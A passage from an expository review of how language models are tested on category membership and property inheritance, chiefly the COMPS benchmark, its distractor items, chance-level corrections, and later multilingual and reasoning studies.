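The students rejected "All fruits are vegetables" almost as fast as "All fruits are hills", although fruits and vegetables are much more closely related. They were slower to reject "All fruits are flowers", whose terms are slightly less related than fruits and vegetables. The feature-comparison model predicts the opposite order for the vegetable and flower sentences. But relatedness still seems to matter. Among the counterexample sentences, the more related ones took longer to reject, even after Holyoak and Glass allowed for how common the counterexample was. When Edward Smith, one of the psychologists behind the feature-comparison model, repeated part of the experiment, participants rejected absurd sentences reliably faster than even the easiest contradictions.

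Two false items can therefore be equally similar to the truth and still differ in difficulty. The same is probably true for language models, because people often write in books and on websites that penguins can't fly, but hardly ever that horses have no stripes.

### False items change how people judge true ones

Hampton's 1997 experiments, which separated association from typicality, also varied the false items. Ninety-six students judged whether words belonged to categories. For half the students, every false item was unrelated to its category, and the instructions encouraged speed. For the other half, 60% of the false items were related, and the instructions advised caution.

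The cautious group took about 1,340 ms to reject related false items and about 1,050 ms to reject unrelated ones. The fast group rejected the same unrelated items in about 790 ms. Response times to true items also differed between the groups. Among words that the students had not seen in a preliminary task, responses to typical members were faster than responses to atypical ones by 23 ms in the fast group and 114 ms in the cautious group. Responses to members that people often name when listing a category were faster than responses to rarely named ones by 42 ms in the fast group and 57 ms in the cautious group, a much smaller difference between the groups.

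According to Hampton, easy false items let people answer "true" whenever a word and a category seem associated. Related false items make that strategy unreliable, so people compare the word with the category more carefully, which takes longest for atypical members. The errors fit this account, since students in the fast group made more errors on rarely named members and those in the cautious group made more on atypical ones. But Hampton changed the instructions along with the false items, so the differences between the groups may not be due to the false items alone.

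A language model scored by probability doesn't adapt in this way. It processes each sentence separately, so its score for "A zebra has striped patterns" is the same whether the experimenter compares it with the same sentence about a horse or about a bottle. Harder false items therefore change only what the experimenter can conclude from the comparison.

### Four ways to choose the false concept

COMPS keeps the property and the true concept fixed and varies the false one. For each property in their extended norms, Misra and colleagues took up to ten concepts that have it and paired each with four that lack it. Three of the four are the most similar concepts available, each by a different measure, and the fourth is random.

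This produced 49,280 pairs, or 12,320 combinations of a property and a true concept, each with four false concepts. The pairs cover 3,645 properties, so a property has three or four true concepts on average. Without the limit of ten true concepts per property, a general property such as "can breathe" would contribute 608 pairs (152 animals with four false concepts each) instead of 40.

The taxonomic measure is Wu-Palmer similarity, which uses the IsA hierarchy in WordNet:

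similarity = 2 × depth of the nearest shared superordinate ÷ (depth of concept A + depth of concept B)

Depth is the number of levels from the top, counting the top as 1. Suppose a hierarchy runs from THING through ANIMAL, MAMMAL, HOOFED MAMMAL and EQUINE to HORSE and ZEBRA. HORSE and ZEBRA are at level 6 and EQUINE is at level 5, so their similarity is 2 × 5 ÷ (6 + 6) = 0.83. If DEER comes directly under HOOFED MAMMAL, it is at level 5, and its similarity to ZEBRA is 2 × 4 ÷ (6 + 5) = 0.73. If BOTTLE comes under THING and ARTEFACT, it is at level 3, and its similarity to ZEBRA is 2 × 1 ÷ (6 + 3) = 0.22. These values depend on how finely the hierarchy is divided, so adding a level between MAMMAL and HOOFED MAMMAL would raise the similarity of HORSE and ZEBRA.

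The second measure is Jaccard similarity, the share of properties that two concepts have in common:

similarity = properties that both concepts have ÷ properties that at least one of them has

If a zebra has four legs, hooves, a mane and stripes, and a deer has four legs, hooves and antlers, they share two of five properties and score 0.40. The real lists are much longer. Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data, gives a similarity of 0.914 for lime and lemon in COMPS, which corresponds to 74 shared properties out of 81. (COMPS uses the pair to test "adds flavor to food", supposedly true only of the lime, so it also illustrates the gaps in the norms.)

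The third measure comes from the contexts in which words occur. Misra and colleagues used GloVe vectors, which are word embeddings fitted to counts of neighbouring words, and compared them by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In a simplified example, "zebra" occurs 4 times near "safari" and 3 times near "grass", "giraffe" 12 and 5 times, and "horse" 0 and 5 times. The lengths are 5, 13 and 5. The cosine of "zebra" and "giraffe" is (4 × 12 + 3 × 5) ÷ (5 × 13) = 0.97, while that of "zebra" and "horse" is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.60. "Giraffe" is more similar to "zebra" even though it occurs much more often, because the cosine depends on the proportions between the counts, not their size. Two words can therefore score highly by occurring near the same other words,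 even if they seldom occur near each other.

Misra and colleagues illustrate the four choices with the property "has striped patterns" and the true concept ZEBRA.

| How the false concept was chosen | False concept | Similarity to ZEBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy (Wu-Palmer) | HORSE | 0.88 |
| Shared properties (Jaccard) | DEER | 0.63 |
| Co-occurrence (cosine) | GIRAFFE | 0.75 |
| Random | BAT | not used |

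The numbers are on different scales, so the table doesn't show that zebras are more like giraffes than like deer.

### What the horse, the deer and the giraffe rule out

HORSE and ZEBRA have the same superordinates in the small hierarchy above, so a horse inherits everything that a zebra inherits from EQUINE, MAMMAL or ANIMAL. A model that had learned only which category each animal belongs to would have no basis for choosing the zebra, so a correct answer requires more specific knowledge. For the same reason, the pair can't test property inheritance. Stripes are stored with ZEBRA, or perhaps computed from similarity to other striped things, rather than inherited through an IsA link.

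For other properties, category knowledge determines the correct answer. One pair in COMPS tests "is a mammal" with WALRUS as the true concept and SHARK as the false one. Both are large sea animals, so a model that relied on general resemblance could easily confuse them, but the IsA link from WALRUS to MAMMAL distinguishes them.

The rule for choosing false concepts is awkward for studying inheritance, because it gives the easiest comparisons to properties at the top of the hierarchy, which Collins and Quillian used to look for it. Every animal in the norms can breathe, so the nearest false concept for "A dog can breathe" has to be a plant or an object. The wider the category that shares a property, the less similar the false concept must be, so distinctive properties such as stripes get the hardest comparisons.

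The deer shares most of the zebra's listed properties, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by judging how zebra-like an animal is in general. Giraffes appear in the same kind of text as zebras, so a model that had learned only to associate stripes with safaris and African wildlife would have little reason to choose the zebra over the giraffe.

The three similarity measures compare the false concept with the true concept, not with the property, so none of them rules out a shortcut based on the association between the words "zebra" and "striped". Texts about zebras mention stripes more often than texts about horses, deer and giraffes do, and a model that had learned only this difference would get all four pairs right. To rule out the shortcut, a pair would need a false concept that also occurs often with the words for the property. PENGUIN is such a concept for "can fly", because people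 often write that penguins can't fly.

A word such as BONE tests something different. Suppose the property is "can bark" and the true concept is DOG. The table shows what each of three kinds of information would contribute.

| Information used | DOG or CAT? | DOG or BONE? | DOG or TABLE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which things are animals | undecided | right | right |
| Which words occur in texts about dogs | depends on the texts | little help | right |
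| The fact that dogs bark and the others don't | right | right | right |

BONE is hard for a model that relies on the topic of a text but trivial for one that uses categories, while CAT is hard for a model that relies on broad categories. A test with both kinds of false concept could show which of the two a model relies on, but COMPS has few like BONE. In 21 of the first 25 combinations of property and true concept on the Hugging Face page, which are in alphabetical order of property, the false concept selected by co-occurrence is of broadly the same kind as the true one, such as a potato for rice or a frog for a lizard (counting a calf as a body part when the true concept is a leg). The four exceptions are a sock for a toe, a ball for a foot, a plate for a seal and a chest of drawers for an arm. The last two seem to have arisen because "seal" and "chest" each have another meaning.

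For the same reason, the three similarity measures often test nearly the same thing. Horses, deer and giraffes are all hoofed mammals. The Jaccard measure counts IsA properties such as "is a mammal", so it partly repeats the taxonomic one. If a model ranks the horse, the deer or the giraffe above the zebra, the experimenter can't tell whether taxonomy, shared properties or shared contexts caused the error.

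The random concept is supposed to be easy to rule out, but BAT is an odd example because "A bat has striped patterns" could refer to the animal or the sports equipment. The first reading compares two mammals, and the second compares an animal with an object. Of the 25 random concepts on the Hugging Face page, seven belong to the same broad category as the true concept (food, utensil or animal), including an avocado paired with a gherkin and a mouse paired with a seal.

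### How 22 models did

Misra and colleagues tested 22 models from six families, with between 11 million and 6 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). GPT-J, the largest, gave "has hooves" a higher log probability after "A horse" (−3.83) than after "A dog" (−4.96), so it got that pair right. All 22 models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

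Accuracy averaged 68.4% across all models and all four kinds of false concept. Replacing random false concepts with similar ones lowered accuracy by as much as 25 percentage points. The highest accuracy on any of the three similarity measures was 76%, by GPT-J with co-occurrence neighbours. The lowest accuracy with random concepts was 71%, by a model with 125 million parameters. A small model with easy comparisons thus scored almost as well as one nearly fifty times its size with hard comparisons, so a published accuracy means little without a description of the false items.

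The models did about equally well whether the false concept was chosen for its taxonomic, property or co-occurrence similarity to the true one. Misra and colleagues conclude that different kinds of similarity affect the models in much the same way. They may be right, but the scores would also be similar if the three measures had selected equally confusable animals, as they did for the zebra.

COMPS also reports a stricter score, in which a model gets credit for a property and its true concept only if it prefers the true concept to all four false ones. GPT-J had the highest overall score, 53%. The best scores differed by type of property.

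| Type of property | Example | Best score on all four comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | is a mammal | 71% |
| Functional | is used to hit nails | 57% |
| Visual | has webbed feet | 50% |
| Encyclopedic | uses electricity | 48% |
| Other perceptual | makes grunting sounds | 43% |

Misra and colleagues attribute the weak results for perceptual properties to reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what readers can see for themselves. This is plausible, but the sampling rule could also explain the strong taxonomic results. Every false concept for "is a mammal" has to come from outside the mammals, whereas a false concept for "has webbed feet" can be another bird, so the taxonomic comparisons may have been easier. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the types of property on pairs with equal similarity, which the published similarity values make possible.

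### Chance is closer to 20% than to 6.25%

Misra and colleagues compare the strict score with a chance level of 6.25%. They get this by multiplying the chance of guessing each comparison correctly:

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16 = 6.25%

This would be correct if the four comparisons were independent, like coin tosses, but a model assigns one score to the zebra and uses it in all four, so they are not independent.

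Suppose a model's scores have nothing to do with stripes. There are five scores, one each for the zebra, the horse, the deer, the giraffe and the bat, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The zebra therefore wins all four comparisons with a probability of 1/5, or 20%. The calculation can also go one comparison at a time. The zebra has a 1/2 chance of beating the horse. If it does, its score is probably fairly high, so its chance of also beating the deer is 2/3, then 3/4 for the giraffe and 4/5 for the bat:

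½ × ⅔ × ¾ × ⅘ = 1/5 = 20%

GPT-J's results show that the four comparisons are dependent. It scored at most 76% with each of the three kinds of similar concept. If the comparisons were independent, its strict score would have been at most 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 × 1 = 44%, even with a perfect score on random concepts. Its actual strict score was 53%.

GPT-J still did much better than chance, but its score is about two and a half times the chance level instead of eight and a half times. The 20% chance level is approximate because it assumes that true and false concepts are otherwise alike, whereas some words may make almost any property phrase more probable.

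Combinations also share scores when they have the same neighbour for the same property. On the Hugging Face page, FLOUR is the taxonomic neighbour for six of the eight foods that "add flavor to food", and EAR is the neighbour for all six body parts that "allow movement". If a model gives "allows movement" a high probability after "An ear", it may get all six comparisons wrong. The 49,280 pairs therefore provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate trials would, and an error estimate that treats them as separate will be too small.

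The strict score is also more sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the similar false concepts actually had the property, and the mistakes were independent, about 14% of the combinations would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.95³). A model with perfect knowledge could be marked wrong on all of those.

### The same pairs in 17 languages

A person who knows that toasters heat food knows it in every language they speak. To test whether the same is true of language models, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) created *XCOMPS* by translating the COMPS concepts, their properties and the false concepts into 17 languages: Arabic, Catalan, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hungarian, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Russian, Spanish, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

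Language experts first translated the concepts and properties into German and Chinese by hand. GPT-4o then translated them into the other 15 languages, using the English, German and Chinese versions together so that each could clear up ambiguities in the others. In an example from He and colleagues, the English "bat" is ambiguous, but the German "Schläger" can only mean the sports equipment, which they took to be the intended concept. People who knew each language corrected the translations, and GPT-4o then assembled the sentences. One set pairs a toaster, which "is used for heating food", with a coffee maker (taxonomy), a refrigerator (shared properties), a kettle (co-occurrence) and a wren (random).

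They tested one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three ways:

- They turned the property into a question, put both sentences in the prompt, and compared the probabilities of the two concepts as answers.
- They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two complete sentences.
- They trained a simple classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using the model's internal activity, and reported the result for whichever layer of the network gave the highest score.

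The main result from English also held in the other languages. Scores were high only when the false concept was random, and they were lower with each of the three kinds of similar concept. The model also did worse in languages with less training text, such as Hungarian and Catalan, than in English. Results from sentence probabilities and from the classifier were closely correlated.

Only the prompting method has the model process the false concept together with the true one, so the model, like Hampton's students, could respond differently to a kettle than to a wren. He et al. regard this method as measuring performance and the classifier as measuring competence, the knowledge behind the performance. But the classifier may not measure competence, because it has its own training data. If sentences about the same concept occur in both its training and test sets, it can learn that sentences about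 flour are usually false without using the model's knowledge of flour. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores also favours the classifier over the other two methods.

Unlike COMPS, which scores only the property phrase, the second method scores the whole sentence, so differences between languages may partly reflect how common the words for toasters and wrens are in each language.

He and colleagues also report that scores fall as word structure becomes more complex. Scores were highest for analytic languages, which use few word endings, lower for inflectional ones, and lowest for agglutinative ones, which build words from long strings of parts. However, only Vietnamese and Chinese represent the first group, and only Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish the last. Some of the sentences also contain grammatical errors. The Hungarian example about the toaster lacks the ending that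 marks "toaster" as the object of "use", and the Spanish one lacks an article. Assembling sentences from separately translated parts is most likely to cause errors in languages where a noun's ending depends on the rest of the sentence. The model's lower scores in those languages could therefore be due to bad grammar rather than weaker knowledge of the concepts.

### COMPS as a test for small models

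COMPS has since been used regularly in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter. The competition's standard tracks allow at most 10 or 100 million words, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists COMPS among six tests in the 2026 competition that evaluate models without further training.

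Small models produce noisy results, so a test is useful only if it can detect real improvements. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* relies mainly on COMPS and on BLiMP, a grammar test that also uses minimal pairs, because three of the other tests seemed noisier. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) provides some support for this choice. Giving small models visual information at the start of training raised their COMPS scores by 1.30 points on average, with a gain in all nine versions tried. Repeating one version with three different random starting points gave gains of 1.46, 1.05 and 0.77 points. COMPS was the only test of this type whose scores changed in the same direction each time. However, the gain may not come from pairs such as zebra and horse, because the competition's COMPS score combines several ways of presenting the pairs.

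Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, tested a larger model, Pythia-12b, at 19 points in its training. They compared its results on COMPS with those on their own test of phrases such as "let alone". Accuracy on COMPS levelled off fairly early, well before the model began to interpret those phrases correctly, while its scores on another test of world knowledge rose more gradually.

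A single average can't show what the model had learned by then. It might have mastered the random pairs and stopped improving on the similar ones, or it might have learned most of both and run into errors in the answer key. Separate curves for the four kinds of false concept would help to distinguish these possibilities, as would examining the pairs the model still got wrong. For example, choosing a lemon over a lime as something that adds flavour to food counts as an error, but it doesn't show a lack of knowledge, because both fruits do.

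## COMPS with invented words and distractors

A model can assign a higher probability to "A robin can fly" than to "A penguin can ..." without inferring anything, since its training text may have contained sentences about flying robins. Misra and colleagues therefore built another version of COMPS around invented words. A typical true item is "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." The false item only replaces "robin" with "penguin."

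The item gives the IsA link from WUG to ROBIN, and the model has to supply the fact that robins fly. As with the muffelet, the IsA link is the only new link needed.

This version covers only the 152 animals in COMPS. It has 13,888 pairs, with the same false concepts as before, and uses four invented words (wug, dax, blicket and fep) equally often. The score is still the log probability of the property phrase alone.

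The invented word removes the phrase "a robin can fly", so a model cannot succeed just by having memorized it. However, the association between "robin" and "fly" still favours the true item, so a model could succeed without using the word "wug".

### Adding a distractor

To remove that shortcut, Misra and colleagues gave the false concept an invented name too. In the context, a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin. The conclusion is that a wug can fly in the true item and that a dax can fly in the false item. Both items mention the same two animals in the same order, so an association between "robin" and "fly" helps them equally. To choose correctly, a model must keep track of which name belongs to which animal.

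The sentence about the dax is the distractor. It comes either before the sentence about the wug or between that sentence and the conclusion. The order matters because a model might favour the most recent name. The table shows how each strategy would perform.

| Strategy | Familiar animals only | Invented word | Distractor first | Distractor in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the phrase "a robin can fly" | right | tie | tie | tie |
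| Associate "robin" with "fly" | right | right | tie | tie |
| Favour the name mentioned last | does not apply | tie | right | wrong |
| Know that robins fly and apply it to the wug | right | right | right | right |

These are the average results for the 22 models that Misra and colleagues tested in 2022. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar animals only | 67.1% |
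| Invented word | 68.9% |
| Distractor first | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | 47.2% |

The invented word alone made almost no difference to accuracy, so the models can't have depended on remembering exact phrases. The distractor made a large difference, especially when it was next to the conclusion. Accuracy averaged over the two orders was 53.2%, so the models can rarely have used inheritance.

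The order mattered most for models that process text from left to right, such as the GPT family. Among these, the larger models did worse with the distractor in between. GPT-J, the largest of the 22, scored about 24%, 26.2 points below chance, even on items where it had gotten the underlying fact right. A model guessing between the names would score about 50%, so GPT-J systematically preferred the wrong name. Misra and colleagues attribute this to a recency bias, a tendency to attach the property to the name mentioned last. Models that fill in blanks also did worse with distractors but showed no consistent effect of order, perhaps because they use the text on both sides of a blank.

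GPT-J's scores for "has hooves" show the effect in one item, where a fep is a horse and a wug is a dog.

| Context | Log probability after "a fep" (true) | Log probability after "a wug" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Only one invented word, as a horse or as a dog | −2.15 (fep is a horse) | −3.39 (fep is a dog) |
| Dog sentence, then horse sentence | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| Horse sentence, then dog sentence | −3.62 | −3.09 |

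In the first row, the invented word is "fep" in both items. Without a distractor, the phrase was about 3.5 times as probable for the horse as for the dog. With a distractor, GPT-J was wrong in both orders. The phrase was only slightly more probable for the wrong name when the dog sentence came first and the fep was the more recent name, but about 1.7 times as probable when the dog sentence came last. Some of the error could also come from a general preference for "wug" over "fep", which is why the full test rotates the invented words.

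The recency bias must depend on the name as well as the last animal mentioned. A model that predicted the property only from the last animal would give "has hooves" the same probability after either name, because the last animal is the same in both items. Any property may be easier to predict for something the text has just introduced, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Misra and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on the invented words they had chosen. "Wug" comes from a well-known experiment on children's grammar, where it names a birdlike creature, so it may have appeared in the models' training data. When they substituted newly generated words such as "ruhisin" and "kifosa", the average model kept the same preference in 93% of pairs without a distractor, but in only about 73% of pairs with one. The general pattern of results held, but many decisions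 about pairs with a distractor must have been close to arbitrary, since changing meaningless names reversed them.

Larger models available at the time had the same problem. On a sample of 1,200 pairs per version, the largest GPT-3 model and its later variants scored about 91% without a distractor. With the distractor in between, all four sizes of GPT-3 scored below chance. Further training on code and on human demonstrations did not consistently improve performance.

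COMPS has no human baseline for the distractor items. People who can look back at the sentences would probably do well, but Misra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The scores therefore show that the models fell short of correct inference, but not how far they fell short of people.

### Right about the wug, wrong about the robin

A model can also make the right inference when it has the underlying fact wrong. It may score "a wug can fly" higher when the wug is a robin than when it is a penguin, yet score "A penguin can fly" higher than "A robin can fly". Misra and colleagues call such successes spurious, because the wug can't inherit a property that the model doesn't attribute to robins.

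The next table separates the items by whether the models got the matching pair of familiar animals right. The figures in the middle column are estimates from the published averages.

| Version | Accuracy when the familiar pair was right | Accuracy when the familiar pair was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word | about 82% | 41.3% |
| Distractor first | about 61% | 55.6% |
| Distractor in between | about 49% | 42.8% |

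A model that consistently applied what it had learned, including its mistakes, would score 100% in the middle column and 0% in the last. Some departures from these scores are harmless. If a model assigns two sentences almost equal probability, even a small change of wording can reverse their order, and adding "A wug is a … Therefore" is a large change, so a correct answer in the last column doesn't have to come from a shortcut.

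When models got the familiar pair wrong, their accuracy fell by half without a distractor but by only about 5 to 7 points with one. With a distractor, then, whether a model knew the fact about robins had little bearing on its answer about the wug, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it inferred the answer from the fact.

### Giving models the instructions that people get

Participants in psychology experiments receive instructions and often practise first, but the 2022 models received only the test sentences. Lampinen had objected to such "zero-shot" comparisons because models are trained to continue all kinds of text, and a bare sentence doesn't indicate which kind the experimenter wants. Misra and colleagues accepted the objection but warned that worked examples could introduce new shortcuts.

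Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, designed a test to account for that risk. They tested 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, giving each up to six worked examples before each distractor item, with or without instructions. One set of instructions asked the model to help visiting aliens learn about animals on Earth. The examples and test items shared no animals, properties or invented words.

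In some sets of examples, the correct name was always introduced first, and in others it was always introduced last. Each set therefore fitted two rules, one based on inheritance and one based on position. Misra and colleagues then tested the models on items where the two rules agreed and on items where they conflicted.

They also turned the items into questions. After the two sentences about the invented animals, the model had to say which one has a flat tail. Suppose the first name was correct in all the examples, and a model has learned only to choose the first name.

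| Test item | Correct answer | Answer under the position rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gek is a beaver. A wif is a gorilla. | gek | gek | right |
| A gek is a gorilla. A wif is a beaver. | wif | gek | wrong |

The position rule gets every item of the first type right and every item of the second type wrong, so it averages 50%. A model that inherits properties correctly gets both types right. The gap between the two scores shows how much a model depends on position. For example, a model that reasoned correctly on 40% of the items and followed the position rule on the rest would score 100% on the first type and 40% on the second, for an average of 70%.

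On the original sentences, the eight models not trained to follow instructions began near chance on average and improved steadily with more examples, until they did about as well on the invented animals as on the familiar ones. With instructions but no examples, they stayed at chance. The models tested in 2022 therefore failed partly because they did not recognise the task, as Lampinen had suspected.

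The results were less favourable on the question version. GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7b, Llama-2-7b and OLMo-7B did much better when the position rule gave the right answer, and sometimes fell below chance when it didn't. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed some of the same tendency but stayed well above chance overall.

Misra and colleagues had expected this difference. In the question version, the answer is one of the two names, so a model can easily follow the rule "choose the first name". In the sentence version, the experimenter supplies the name and scores only the property that follows. Even if a model has learned to expect a conclusion about the first name, that expectation contributes little to the score. Success on the sentences is therefore weaker evidence against position rules than success on the questions.

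The other four models had additional training to follow instructions, and all scored above chance on both versions. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B did equally well with or without examples. The instruction-tuned OLMo-7B was less reliable, because on the questions it favoured the first name even when the last name was the correct answer in every example. The experiment could show that this bias was fixed, rather than learned from the examples, only because it included both kinds of example.

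### Leaving the IsA link unstated

COMPS states the IsA link and relies on the model to recall the property. Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) had earlier given the model the property instead, in *Leap-Of-Thought*. They told it that mammals have belly buttons and that fish do not, and had it judge whether a whale has one. The model had to supply the fact that a whale is a mammal.

Talmor and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, on about 31,000 examples of such reasoning. A false item might say that a salmon has a belly button. It would have the same property and the same kind of supporting statements as the item about the whale, so the model couldn't succeed just by answering "true" whenever the text mentioned belly buttons. The animals and categories in the test had not appeared in training.

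| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the statement to judge | 65.2% |
| The statement and the property rules, but no IsA links | 88.8% |
| The statement, the property rules and the IsA links | 99.7% |

RoBERTa's score of 65.2% means it could already get some of the answers right, either from its training or by guessing. The rise to 88.8% shows that it could often apply a rule about mammals to the whale even when the input left out the fact that a whale is a mammal.

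To find out why the model sometimes failed, Talmor and colleagues tested it separately on the links, by having it classify sentences such as "A whale is a mammal" as true or false. It got 99.7% of the property items right when it had classified all the relevant links correctly, but only 13.0% when it had classified them all incorrectly. Adding the correct links to the text for the misclassified cases raised overall accuracy from 88.8% to 98.3%.

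RoBERTa's answers followed from its beliefs, even when those beliefs were false, a consistency that was missing from the distractor results in COMPS. This also held for imaginary properties, such as belonging to "group-1", which the model could not have learned beforehand. Accuracy on those items was 95.0% when all the relevant beliefs supported the right answer and 7.1% when they all supported the wrong one.

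The comparison is not entirely fair because the COMPS models had no training on the task. But training can't be the whole explanation. Another version of RoBERTa was trained separately on general yes-or-no questions and on reasoning from stated rules, but never on combining the two. The rules still raised its accuracy from 65.4% to 79.1%.

Similarity may also have helped. A simpler network that started from GloVe word embeddings, with no other pretraining, went from 61.3% to 76.1% when it received the rules. It may have learned to apply the rule for whichever category's embedding was closer to the animal's. A judgment that "a whale is a mammal" could rest on the same closeness, so the link between beliefs and answers doesn't prove that RoBERTa represented category membership separately from similarity.

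### How current models do

The distractor items remain difficult for very small models. In 2026, *Augustinian BabyLM* reported that small models given visual information at the start of training gained 1.37 points of accuracy on COMPS items with familiar concepts and 3.65 points on items with an invented word, but their accuracy hardly changed on items with distractors.

Large models no longer have trouble with short inferences about invented categories. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) asked 14 models whether the conclusion followed in each of 160 arguments. One argument concluded that robins have feathers because robins are birds and birds have feathers. Half the arguments used nonsense terms such as "blargs" and "zimons".

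| Model | Accuracy | Same answer with real and nonsense terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 69.8% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 59.2% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 51.9% | 76.7% |

The last column is informative only for models that are also accurate. Llama 3.2 3B gave consistent answers mainly because it rejected nearly everything, including 84% of the valid arguments.

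The invalid arguments included some with true conclusions, such as "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers". A model that judged arguments by the plausibility of their conclusions would accept this one. The four best models lost less than two points when plausibility and logic conflicted, so they can't have depended much on plausibility.

GPT-5 performed similarly. According to *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), it judged 255 of 256 syllogisms correctly when the words were meaningful, and all 256 when long strings of random symbols replaced the words. Its explanations were less reliable. When it also had to draw a diagram of the categories, the diagram was wrong for 16 of the 255 syllogisms it had judged correctly.

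These arguments use "all", but most everyday knowledge has exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on defaults such as "birds fly". Some items included an exception, such as penguins, and some used invented kinds, such as "zarpies". Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%. The models answered items about real and invented kinds similarly.

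Kirkpatrick and Sterken put chance at 50%, but "yes" was the right answer to about 80% of the questions. Phi-2 scored 80.07% and Code Llama 7B 19.93%, which add up to exactly 100%, as they would if Phi-2 had always answered "yes" and Code Llama 7B always "no". The best models scored well above 80%, but several models whose scores look respectable against a 50% baseline did not.

The models also had difficulty telling a default from a strict rule. When asked whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", a model should answer "no", because "cats are cute" allows exceptions. The 28 models averaged only 25% on items of this type.

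All these tests state both the category link and the property, so they don't show whether a model can combine a stated link with a fact from memory, as COMPS requires. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and remembered facts directly, using chains of facts such as "the director of this film was born in that year". These are not IsA links, but a model has to combine them in the same way. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

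In one condition, the prompt stated the facts with invented names and mixed them with 16 decoy chains about the same relations. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered every two-step question correctly, and each got at least 94% of the three-step questions right. Keeping names apart is much harder in this test than in a single sentence about a dax, so the confusion that COMPS found in 2022 is not a general weakness of current large models.

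When the same models had to recall both facts from memory, they answered only 37–64% of the two-step questions correctly, although Detkov and colleagues had confirmed that the models could recall each fact separately. The COMPS items fall between these conditions because they state one fact and require the model to recall the other. The results suggest that recalling facts and combining them in a single step is now harder for models than tracking invented names.

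Longer chains also cause errors. Kimi's accuracy on stated facts fell from 99% at three steps to 58% at five and 29% at six. Models that write out their reasoning can follow longer chains, but only up to a point. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested o3-mini, o3 and DeepSeek R1 on rules with invented attributes, such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf". The models had to choose the next step of a proof when several rules applied but only one led to the goal. They did well on simple problems, but their accuracy dropped abruptly once they had to search far enough ahead to find the right rule.

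Training can raise this limit considerably, even for a small model that answers without writing out its reasoning. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on similar problems and gradually increased how far it had to look ahead. It reached 98% accuracy on problems that required looking up to 256 steps ahead. With the same amount of computation but no gradual increase, it levelled off at about 45%, close to the accuracy of guessing between two branches. Progress slowed as training continued, and Huang and colleagues estimate that each model has a maximum depth, which is greater for larger models.

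## Separating category membership from similarity in language models

A language model that extends a new property from birds to robins may have used the IsA link or only similarity. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried to separate these explanations by also testing penguins, which are birds but resemble other birds less, and bees, which resemble birds but aren't birds.

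Every item followed the pattern "If birds are daxable, are bees daxable?" As in COMPS with invented words, the model couldn't use a stored answer. But here the property was invented and the animals were familiar, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned about whether bees are birds.

### Two measures of similarity

The concepts came from *THINGS* (Hebart, Dickter and colleagues, 2019), a database of 1,854 kinds of objects that people can name and photograph. Rodriguez and colleagues matched the objects to word senses in WordNet and kept 44 general categories, from food (291 members) down to jewelry (15). This gave 2,016 true IsA pairs, with some objects belonging to several categories (a cat is both a mammal and an animal).

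One measure of similarity, SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding), comes from people's choices. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, showed people three photographs without labels and asked which object was least like the other two. They gave each object a list of positive numbers and defined the similarity S of two objects by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The model assumes that the probability of grouping A with B is

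p(A with B) = e^S(A,B) ÷ (e^S(A,B) + e^S(A,C) + e^S(B,C))

Suppose a crow and a sparrow have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to a ship. People should then group the two birds with a probability of 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 1.6 + 1.6) = 0.86. Zheng and colleagues started from about 1.45 million choices and adjusted each object's numbers until the probabilities fitted those choices. With just 49 numbers per object, the model predicted 64% of choices on new sets of three, close to the 67% that a perfect model could reach given how often people disagree. The collection has since grown to 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, according to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*.

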